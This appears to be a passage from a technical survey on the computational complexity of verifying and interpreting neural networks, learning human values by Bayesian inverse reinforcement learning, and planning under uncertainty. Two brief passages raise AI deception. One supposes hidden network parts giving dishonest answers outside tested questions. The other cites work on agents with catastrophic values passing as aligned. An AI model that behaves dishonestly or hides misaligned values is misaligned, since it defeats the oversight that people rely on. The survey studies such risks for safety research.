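A "don't know" matters little if developers can train another network that passes. Some already train networks with verification in mind. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP compares ordinary training with two methods meant to make networks robust and easier to verify, on networks of up to 1.1 million parameters. The hardness theorems don't rule this approach out, because they concern verifiers that must give the right answer for every network, and developers can choose which networks to build.

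## Explaining what a neural network does

A verifier can establish that a network never produces a forbidden output for inputs in some region, but people often want to know why a network produced the output it did. Interpretability researchers try to explain this by finding the features of the input that led to a decision, or the parts of the network that carried it out. Theorists have worked out how hard many versions of both tasks are.

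### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models that take n yes/no features and return yes or no. They define three questions about such a model's decisions:

- What is the smallest number of features we would have to change to flip the output?
- What is the smallest set of features that suffices for the output, meaning that the output stays the same whatever values the other features take?
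- If we fix some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes?

Suppose the model is the three-clause formula from earlier sections, which returns yes on five of the eight settings, and the input has x and y true and z false. Changing any one variable still gives a yes, but changing both x and y gives a no, so the smallest change that flips the answer involves two variables. Fixing x and y as true guarantees a yes whatever z is, and no single variable does this, so the smallest sufficient set also has two members. Fixing x and z, or y and z, at their input values also guarantees a yes. If we fix only x as true, three of the four completions give a yes.

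Two further complexity classes describe how hard these questions are. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, this condition holds?", where a computer can check the condition quickly. These questions resemble a game in which each player moves once. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many variable settings satisfy a formula. Most researchers believe the complete problems in both classes are harder than anything in NP.

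| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this set suffice? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A perceptron is a single node that adds up the weights of the features that are present and returns yes if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose four features with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 are all present and the threshold is 6. The heaviest feature alone gives only 5, but the two heaviest give 8, so they form a smallest sufficient set. Removing the heaviest leaves 6, which is still a yes, so changing the answer requires removing at least two features, and removing the two heaviest leaves 3. A program only has to sort the features by weight to find either set. Counting completions is harder because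 it means counting every set of features whose total weight reaches the threshold, a version of the knapsack problem. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can efficiently approximate this count for perceptrons but, under standard assumptions, not for multilayer networks.

To check whether a set of features suffices in a decision tree, a program follows every branch consistent with the fixed features and checks whether all the leaves agree. This is quick, but there may be a huge number of sets. In a neural network, even checking one set is a verification problem like those in the previous section. The search for the smallest set then has the form of a Σ₂ᵖ question: is there a small set such that, for every way of filling in the remaining features, the output stays the same?

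### Trees, networks and the folk claim

People often say that decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues make this precise by calling one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question about its models is in a lower complexity class. By this definition, trees are more interpretable than networks for every question in the table. For the smallest sufficient set, this result requires assuming that NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ, which is equivalent to NP ≠ coNP and so stronger than P ≠ NP. Whether trees or perceptrons are more interpretable depends on the question.

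The definition concerns how much work a computer must do to produce an explanation, not whether a person would understand it. By this standard, trees count as more interpretable even if they have a million leaves. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim theirs is the right one.

Ordinary complexity classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Under finer classes, and assuming that these differ from one another, the smallest change is easier to find for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36. This is a fairly weak result, since it doesn't separate 6 layers from 12.

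### How the verdict depends on the question

The definitions above explain one decision at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also considers sets of features that determine the output on every input. A single decision can have up to roughly 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient sets, but a model has only one minimal set that suffices globally. A program can therefore discard features one at a time, in any order, and always end with the smallest set. Finding a smallest set goes from NP-complete to P for trees, and from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks. However, the global set is less informative, because it lists every feature that ever affects the output. For the three-clause formula, that set is x, y and z.

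For perceptrons, the global version is harder. Suppose the weights are 14, 10, 6 and 1 and the threshold is 19. The feature with weight 1 affects the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 18, and none do. If the threshold were 17, the feature would matter, since 10 + 6 = 16. With many large weights, finding out whether such a sum exists is an NP-complete problem called subset sum.

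All these definitions let the remaining features take any values, even unrealistic ones. An explanation of why a model classified an image as a 0 and not a 1 may have to hold even if the other pixels show part of a cat. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) therefore count only inputs that a second model, the detector, classifies as realistic. They prove that explaining the first model's decisions is then at least as hard as explaining the detector's decisions.

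Suppose a decision tree returns yes on a single input and no on all others. Starting from that input, the smallest realistic change that flips the output leads to the nearest other input that the detector accepts as realistic. If the detector is a neural network, all the difficulty of finding this second input comes from the network. Finding the smallest change for a tree therefore goes from P to NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient set goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For perceptrons, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete even if the detector is another perceptron.

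This undermines the folk claim about trees. Their advantage in the table depends on allowing unrealistic inputs, and it can disappear if recognizing realistic ones takes a neural network.

### How the verdict depends on the model

Many widely used models, such as random forests, take a vote among a large number of decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that such ensembles fall in the same classes as neural networks for all the questions in the table, even if every tree is tiny. The three-clause formula helps explain why. We can check each clause with its own small tree. If we add two trees that always vote no, a majority of the five vote yes only when all three clauses hold. The ensemble therefore computes the formula, and this works for any number of clauses if we adjust the number of trees that always vote no.

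The number of trees matters much more than their size. With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ ways to choose one leaf per tree, and a program can go through them all. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, whereas 100 trees with three leaves each give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For a fixed number of trees, all the questions in the table are therefore in P except the smallest sufficient set, which is NP-hard even for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. Ensembles of linear models are harder to explain, because finding the smallest change is NP-complete with only two models. One model can require a sum of weights to be at least T and the other can require it to be at most T, so the sum must equal T, which is again subset sum.

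Additive models apply a separate function to each feature and add up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that if each feature has only a few possible values, finding the smallest change and finding the smallest sufficient set are both in P, even if the functions are neural networks. A program can try every value of each feature separately and then sort the features, as with a perceptron. This doesn't work if the features are real numbers, because finding the lowest output of even one small network is then a verification problem, and finding the smallest change is NP-complete again. If the functions are smooth curves instead of networks, both problems stay in P even with real-valued features.

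*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that is fast enough to use on neural additive models with real-valued features. A verifier first estimates how far each feature could pull the output towards the opposite decision, and refines the estimates until it can rank the features. A search then finds how many of the top-ranked features must stay fixed. With 30 features, this search takes about five checks of the whole model, whereas trying every set of features could take a billion.

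They compared it with an older method that drops features one by one, starting with those to which the output is least sensitive:

| Data set | New algorithm | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

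The older method guarantees only a set from which no feature can be dropped, and it was faster on the last data set. Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 sample points took only five to seven seconds on CREDIT and FICO HELOC, but just 31% and 25% of the resulting sets, respectively, were sufficient.

Additive models can't represent everything a general network can. For example, no additive model can return yes when exactly one of two features is present and no otherwise. If either feature alone pushes the total over the threshold, then the total must also be over the threshold when both are present or when neither is. Developers who choose an additive model for its explanations may therefore lose accuracy.

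### Finding the network circuit behind a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a network. Its practitioners often look for a network circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons or larger components that produces some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this search for multilayer networks, treating each neuron as a unit. Their main definitions are these:

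- A network circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the full network after we delete all the other neurons.
- It is *minimal* if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A minimal network circuit need not be the smallest in the network.
- A set of neurons is *necessary* if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient network circuit.
- An *ablation* query asks for at most u neurons whose deletion changes the network's output.
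- A *patching* query asks for at most k neurons that control the output in the following sense. If we record their activity on one input and copy it into the network's runs on other inputs, the network gives the first input's output every time.

Each definition has a local version, for known inputs, and a global one, for all possible inputs.

| Query | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient network circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
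| Necessary set of at most k neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient network circuit (explained below) | P | Open |

Researchers can check whether a circuit is sufficient for a known input by running it once, so finding such a circuit is a problem in NP. They can therefore translate the problem into a satisfiability formula and try a SAT solver, which may well succeed. When the circuit must be sufficient for all inputs, even checking one candidate is a verification problem.

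Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a network circuit matches the full network on the test data but not on other inputs. A simpler explanation is that a match on some inputs never guarantees a match on others, however easy the circuit was to find.

### Searching a network of 100 neurons

A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Testing one per step, the example machine from the first section would need 40,000 years to check them all. If we only want a circuit of at most ten neurons, there are about 2 × 10¹³ candidates, and the same machine would finish in 20 millionths of a second. But a network of a million neurons has about 3 × 10⁵³ subsets of size ten, which would take about 10²⁸ years to test.

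An algorithm whose running time rose steeply only with the size of the network circuit, like the one for Vertex Cover, would help. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists for finding sufficient network circuits if FPT ≠ W[1], the conjecture that none exists for finding k mutual friends among n people. This holds even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. They use the same techniques to show that finding a small sufficient set of input features is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

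They also rule out several kinds of approximation. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient network circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Nor can polynomial-time algorithms always get as close as we like to the smallest size in percentage terms. These two results don't exclude a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the smallest size.

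Another of their results concerns algorithms whose number of failures grows only polynomially with the input's length, although the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. The theorem doesn't exclude an algorithm that fails on one network in a billion, because such an algorithm would make far more mistakes than this.

Some weaker queries are tractable. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. In a network of 100 neurons, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and delete the first 50. If the output is unchanged, the next test deletes the first 75, and otherwise only the first 25. If deleting all 100 changes the output, about seven tests are enough to find a point where the output is still right but deleting one more neuron changes it.

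The result may be of little use. If the first neuron in the order is essential, the search can end with all 100 neurons, even if that neuron is sufficient on its own. A better order makes this less likely, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest ways to steer the search towards smaller circuits.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a toy network. It has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and six units:

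- unit 1 returns b;
- units 2 and 3 return a;
- units 4 and 5 return 1 if a and b differ, and 0 otherwise;
- unit 6 always returns 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units return 1. Units 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do units 4 and 5, so the output always equals b.

| Kind | Units kept | Effect of removing units |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing unit 1 changes the output |
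| Locally minimal | 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one changes it, but removing both 2 and 3 does not |
| Subset-minimal | 2, 4 | Removing either or both changes it |
| Smallest | 1 | No smaller network circuit works |

The last two rows describe different mechanisms that are both present in the full network. Unit 1 copies b directly, while units 2 and 4 recover b from a and from whether the two inputs differ. Someone who found only the smallest network circuit would miss one of the mechanisms.

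A widely used method, published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because the method runs in polynomial time, it probably can't solve the hard versions of the problem, and that its successes come from finding quasi-minimal network circuits. But finding a minimal network circuit is known to be NP-complete only when its size is limited. It is not known whether finding one of any size is hard.

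### Network circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to find circuits within a network that provably match the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They place a copy of the proposed circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and treat the pair as a single network. A verifier checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Starting from the full network, their algorithm tries removing each unit in turn and leaves it out if the verifier confirms that the outputs still match.

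They tested the method on small image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. The units were individual neurons for the MNIST digits and convolutional filters, each of which looks for one pattern across an image, for the rest. They ran the same search twice, once with sampled inputs and once with the verifier α,β-CROWN:

| Images | Sampling: size and time | Share that matched throughout the region | Verifier: size and time |
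|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 units, 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 19.2 units, 2,971 seconds |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 units, 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 15.8 units, 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 units, 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 29.6 units, 991 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 units, 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 6.8 units, 180 seconds |

Every circuit found with the verifier matched the network throughout its region. These circuits were only slightly larger than those found without the verifier, but finding them took thousands of times as long. Each region was a small neighbourhood of a particular image, so the guarantee doesn't extend to every image the network might receive.

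In these tests, Hadad and colleagues set the activity of the removed units to zero. Critics call this arbitrary, because a unit may never be at zero in normal use. A second kind of guarantee therefore covers any values the removed units could take on inputs from the region. Checking this guarantee took up to an hour and a half per network circuit. Between 33% and 63% of the network circuits found by setting removed units to zero or to their average passed the same test, depending on the data set and method.

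Adding units to a working network circuit can break it. In the toy network, unit 1 works alone but not together with unit 2. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can't happen to network circuits that must meet both guarantees, so removing units one at a time always leads to a subset-minimal network circuit. Each check takes more computation under this stricter requirement, but the same simple search gives a better result.

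A network circuit can sometimes be proved to be the smallest possible. Suppose that removing a certain group of units always breaks the match. Every network circuit that works must include at least one member of that group. Given many such groups, a solver looks for the smallest set that contains a member of each. No working network circuit can be smaller than that set. Finding the set is another NP-complete problem that solvers often handle well. In some runs, the simple search had already found a network circuit of that size, which proved that the circuit was the smallest possible.

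### Whether interpretability is hopeless

In response to the hardness theorems, Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for easier queries that are still useful, or for features of real networks that make the hard queries tractable. They reject the conclusion that nobody will ever understand a large neural network. They accept that training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and often find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour.

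Such failures are weak evidence that the search itself is hard. In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, most of the network circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region because sampling tested too few inputs. When a verifier did the checking instead, the same simple search on the same networks found circuits of nearly the same size that worked throughout the region.

The theorems also set a higher standard than most researchers do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers commonly define a capability by a set of queries and count a network circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on them. They don't need an exact match on every query, and a circuit with 60 neurons may be informative even if 40 would have been enough. The theorems don't show that such circuits are hard to find in trained networks.

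Hardness matters more for claims about all inputs, which safety arguments may need. Suppose researchers find a circuit that accounts for a model's honest answers to 10,000 test questions. Other parts of the network could still produce dishonest answers to other questions. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers all inputs, and current verifiers can handle only small networks. Interpretability could make the proof easier if it revealed structure that a verifier can use.

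Confirming that a harmful mechanism exists is much easier. If researchers report that deleting 50 particular neurons stops a model from giving a dangerous answer to a given question, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it with and without those neurons. Finding the 50 neurons may be very hard in the worst case, but a research group only has to succeed on the model it is studying.

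## Learning human values by exact Bayesian inference

Some researchers would prefer to build a system that starts out unsure what people value and learns it by observing them, rather than verify or interpret one that is already trained. Stuart Russell proposed principles for such systems in 2019, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) treats Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as a way to put them into practice. In the ideal version, the system assigns a prior probability to every possible set of human values, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever it observes someone acting, and chooses its own actions based on the result.

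### From choices to values

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula for the updated probabilities, or posterior:

Pr(R | O) = (1/Z′) × exp(α × [Q*(s₁, a₁, R) + … + Q*(sₘ, aₘ, R)]) × P(R)

- R is a reward function, which gives every state of the world a number for how good it is.
- O is the evidence, a list of m observations: the person took action a₁ in state s₁, and so on.
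- P(R) is the prior probability of R.
- Q*(s, a, R) is the total reward the person could expect, if R were correct, from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. Later rewards count for less.
- α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At 0, the choices are random.
- Z′ is the number that makes the posterior probabilities of all reward functions add up to 1.

Later researchers, including Bajgar and colleagues, also divide the factor for each observed action by the sum of exp(α × Q*) over all the actions available at that moment. Without this step, a reward function that gives every action a high Q* gains probability without explaining the person's choice any better.

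Suppose a woman can go to a library, which is quiet, or a café, which offers company. She may value quiet, company, both, or neither, and we consider these four possible reward functions equally likely. Anything she values is worth 1 to her, and α is 2. She goes to the library.

| She values | Probability of choosing the library | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quiet only | 0.88 | 0.44 |
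| Company only | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The middle column adds up to 2, so dividing each entry by 2 gives the posterior. More choices between the same two places would never distinguish "neither" from "both", but a third option, such as staying at home, would.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent acting on its current beliefs does best by planning for the average reward function. Here quiet is worth 0.69 on average and company 0.31, so an assistant choosing a place for her should pick the library. An agent that has the average needs to plan only once, and most of the computation goes into finding that average.

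Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described a more general ideal. His agent gives each available action the value

Σₕ P₁(h | past, action) × Σ_U U(h) × P₂(U | h)

and takes the action with the highest value. Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations up to the end of its life, and P₁ is the probability of that history given the past and the action. U is a utility function, which scores whole histories, and P₂ is the probability that U is the right one, given everything the agent would have observed by the end of h. The evidence can include conversations and books as well as choices, and the formula doesn't assume that people act almost perfectly. But it leaves open where P₂ comes from, and the sums are enormous. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ histories of 20 steps, and the agent has to sum over all the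 utility functions for each.

### Where the cost comes from

Suppose a person's values consist of k yes/no features, such as whether she cares about quiet, which gives 2^k reward functions. Each one needs its own planning run to compute its Q* values. The table assumes that a run takes a million steps on the example machine from the first section, which carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Features | Reward functions, and planning runs | Time |
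|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a billionth of a second |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 19 minutes |
| 300 | 2.04 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷⁰ years |

A million steps per run is an optimistic estimate. If the agent can see the whole state of the world, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, but a world described by 40 yes/no facts has about 10¹² states. Planning is harder when part of the state is hidden (see the next section).

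The third difficulty is computing Z′, a sum over all the reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions. At each step, their algorithm proposes a slightly different reward function and accepts it with a probability that depends only on the ratio of the two functions' posterior probabilities, so Z′ cancels out. The algorithm also keeps track of the best policy so far and replans only when a proposed change makes that policy suboptimal. After enough steps, the reward functions it visits are approximately a random sample from the posterior.

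Ramachandran and Amir prove that a modest number of steps can be enough. With N states and a uniform prior, about N² log(1/ε) steps bring the sample within an error ε, provided that no reward is larger than a constant divided by N. They don't consider this a real restriction, since shrinking all the rewards by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged.

The limit on reward size is more of a restriction than the paper suggests. Making the rewards smaller without increasing α makes the person's choices more random, so each choice reveals less. In the case the proof covers, the evidence can change the relative probability of two reward functions only by a bounded factor, however large N is. If rewards can be as large as 1, the same proof gives a number of steps that grows exponentially with N. The theorem therefore doesn't show that sampling is fast when behaviour reveals a lot about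 someone's values.

### Whether a better method could avoid the search

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference is NP-hard.

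Exact inference is also #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions, because an exact probability gives the count. The three-clause formula from earlier sections has eight settings, and a random setting makes it true with probability 5/8, so it has five solutions. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) showed that counting is intractable even for some formulas whose satisfiability is easy to decide. For example, setting every variable to true always satisfies a formula without negations, but counting its solutions can still be hard.

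Approximation doesn't help in general, as Dagum and Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*. According to Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, guaranteeing any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so even a slight improvement on this useless method is hard to guarantee.

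To see why, suppose we had a fast method with a guaranteed error of at most 0.4. We could use it to estimate the probability that x is true given that the formula is true, then set x to the value with the higher estimated probability. For the three-clause formula, the correct probability is 3/5. The estimate might be as low as 0.2, in which case we would set x to false, but we could still find a solution because two of the five have x false. We would never choose a value that no solution has, because its correct probability would be 0 and its estimated probability at most 0.4. Fixing the variables one at a time this way finds a solution to any satisfiable formula, and so solves an NP-complete problem.

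Random sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that no efficient randomized algorithm works on all networks unless such algorithms can solve every problem in NP. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) finds that most ways of relaxing the problem leave it about as hard as before. The exception is to accept an answer that is probably within a given factor of the correct one, and even this requires a way to solve NP problems. SAT solvers often succeed in practice, so they can sometimes be used for this.

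These theorems are about Bayesian networks in general. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2010) shows that the special case of inferring values is also NP-hard when a person can have many goals at once. The reduction turns each variable of a 3-SAT formula into a possible goal and each clause into an action, which the person takes exactly when her goals satisfy the clause. If an observer sees her take every action, the only combinations of goals that explain her behaviour are those that satisfy the formula. The probability tables already specify what she would do given her goals, so the problem is hard even though the observer doesn't have to do any planning.

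### Structures that make inference feasible

Blokpoel and colleagues also identify easy cases. Inference is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of goals, since an observer can try every combination of a few goals. It is also tractable if one combination is much more probable than all the others together.

The most general condition is that the network has small treewidth, a measure of how far its connections are from forming a tree. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explain that a standard algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network. Suppose 300 yes/no features form a chain, each depending directly only on the one before. The treewidth is 1, and 299 four-entry tables can replace one table with 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries.

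Human decisions can easily destroy this structure. Computer scientists measure treewidth on the "moralised" graph, which joins every pair of variables that directly influence the same variable. If 40 of a person's values influence her choice of job, observing that one choice links all 40 to each other. The treewidth is then at least 40, and the algorithm may need a table with about two trillion entries.

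Kwisthout and colleagues also proved that small treewidth is *necessary* for efficient inference, but their proof assumed ETH, so it has been unsupported since October 2026. Martin Grohe had earlier derived a similar but weaker theorem about constraint problems from FPT ≠ W[1], which still stands, so part of the result can probably be recovered. The algorithm for small treewidth doesn't depend on any conjecture.

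The task would also be easier if human values were simple. If people valued things exactly in proportion to the pleasure and pain those things bring, an observer could predict how people would value most new outcomes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values don't seem to reduce to any such principle and depend heavily on context.

### Priors that cover every program

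To avoid leaving out the correct hypothesis, someone might want a prior that includes every hypothesis a computer can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior for prediction in the 1960s. It assigns each sequence the probability that a computer prints it when fed random bits as its program. Each program that prints the sequence contributes 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so a 100-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 110-bit one. AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, uses a similar prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

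No program can compute either of them, because that would require knowing what every program eventually prints. One can approximate Solomonoff's prior by running more and more programs for longer and longer, so that the total rises towards the correct value, but one can never tell from the computation how much is still missing.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI isn't even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite computation may be able to confirm the tie. They construct a limit-computable version by changing how the agent values an infinite future and accepting any action within ε of the best. That version still doesn't indicate when its guesses have settled.

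AIXI receives its rewards from outside and doesn't have to infer them. An agent with a universal prior over human values as well would have this problem in addition to AIXI's. The ideal value learner therefore falls into a different one of the three categories in the first section depending on its prior:

| Prior covers | Exact inference is |
|---|---|
| Every program | Incomputable |
| A large finite set of reward functions | Computable, but intractable in general if P ≠ NP |
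| A small or strongly structured set | Feasible |

According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), defenders of the universal prior reply that it can still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods. But nobody can measure how far a particular method falls short of a standard that can't be computed.

### When behaviour does not determine values

Even unlimited computation would not be enough to learn someone's values from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer still has to separate the person's values from her planner, which is whatever turns those values into actions, including all her biases. At least three explanations always fit:

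- she values doing exactly what she does, and pursues it perfectly;
- she hates doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly bad at avoiding it;
- she values nothing, and simply acts this way.

Any reward function fits any behaviour by a person if we choose a suitable planner. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

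Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, the usual scientific response to such ambiguity, makes things worse. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three above contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of her values and biases must contain more, so it is less simple. Reversing both the values and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so preferring simplicity gives almost no basis for choosing between a person's values and their exact opposite. The argument is not fully formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language. One could choose a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only by already knowing that explanation.

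Ramachandran and Amir's formula avoids the problem by assuming that α is positive. If α were −2 in the library example, "quiet only" and "company only" would swap probabilities, and watching her choose between the two places again would not reveal which sign was right.

This obstacle needs a different remedy from intractability. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, but a few correct assumptions about how people's actions relate to their values might. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Developers could build them into a system but couldn't derive them from observed behaviour alone.

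### What approximate methods give up

Bajgar and colleagues speed up Bayesian value learning by reversing the order of the calculation. Computing Q* values from a reward function requires planning, but one can recover the reward function from Q* values in a single step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action. Their method, QVIRL, therefore learns a distribution over Q* values and derives the rewards from it. It also approximates the exact posterior with a bell-shaped distribution that a neural network can represent.

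They tested it on 100 random worlds, each a grid of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations per world. The grids were small enough for a slower sampling method, ValueWalk, to provide a nearly exact posterior for comparison. AVRIL is an earlier fast method, from 2021. A policy that scores 0 does as well as acting at random, and 100 is the best possible score.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
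|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, since its 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk on average, but when the goal was to do as well as possible in the worst 10% of cases, it scored 49.7 to ValueWalk's 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents unlikely reward functions less accurately. Such errors could matter a great deal for safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can pass as aligned because the encoding of human values is only approximate.

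QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method of this kind had done. No near-exact posterior is available at that scale, so nobody can check the approximation as directly as on the grids. The demonstrators on the grids were simulated and chose actions by the same rule that the inference methods assume. The 90.1% therefore measures how well QVIRL approximates Bayesian inference when that assumption is correct, but does not measure how well it would learn the values of people who make systematic mistakes.

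## Planning for an agent that is unsure what people want

An agent with a correct posterior over someone's values still has to decide what to do. Ramachandran and Amir showed that it can simply plan for the average reward function, but this holds only if the agent will learn nothing more. If it keeps observing the person, it has to weigh what each action might let it learn, and plan a response to everything it might see.

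### From one informed agent to a team

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies which action to take in each state at each step. The yes/no question is whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least K over T steps.

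An agent that always sees the state can find the best policy by working backwards. It works out the best last action in each state, then the best second-to-last action given what those last actions are worth, and so on. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion operations. The problem is in P, although the number of states can be enormous, as described in the previous section.

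In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees observations that depend on the state but not the state itself, so its policy needs an action for every possible history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 1,023 histories over ten steps and about 10³⁰ over 100. The agent can condense each history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to every hidden state, but this doesn't generally reduce the number of cases, because different histories usually lead to different beliefs.

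Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in POMDPs over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The three-clause formula from the first section shows where the hardness comes from. In the POMDP version, the environment secretly picks one clause at random. The agent sets x, a coin toss that the agent can see sets y, and the agent sets z. The agent loses a point if the secret clause is false. Because it doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be sure of losing nothing only if it can make all three true however the coin lands. The best expected reward is therefore 0 exactly when Verifier can force a win in the earlier game, as Verifier can here. The POMDP stays small because each state only needs to record the secret clause, whether it is true yet, and which variable comes next.

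Looking only for policies with a short description doesn't make the problem easy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this version is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains all of NP.

Without a limit on the number of steps, some questions about POMDPs are undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Discounting makes approximate answers possible. If rewards are at most 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 88 steps adds less than 0.001 to the total. An agent can then plan for only the first 88 steps.

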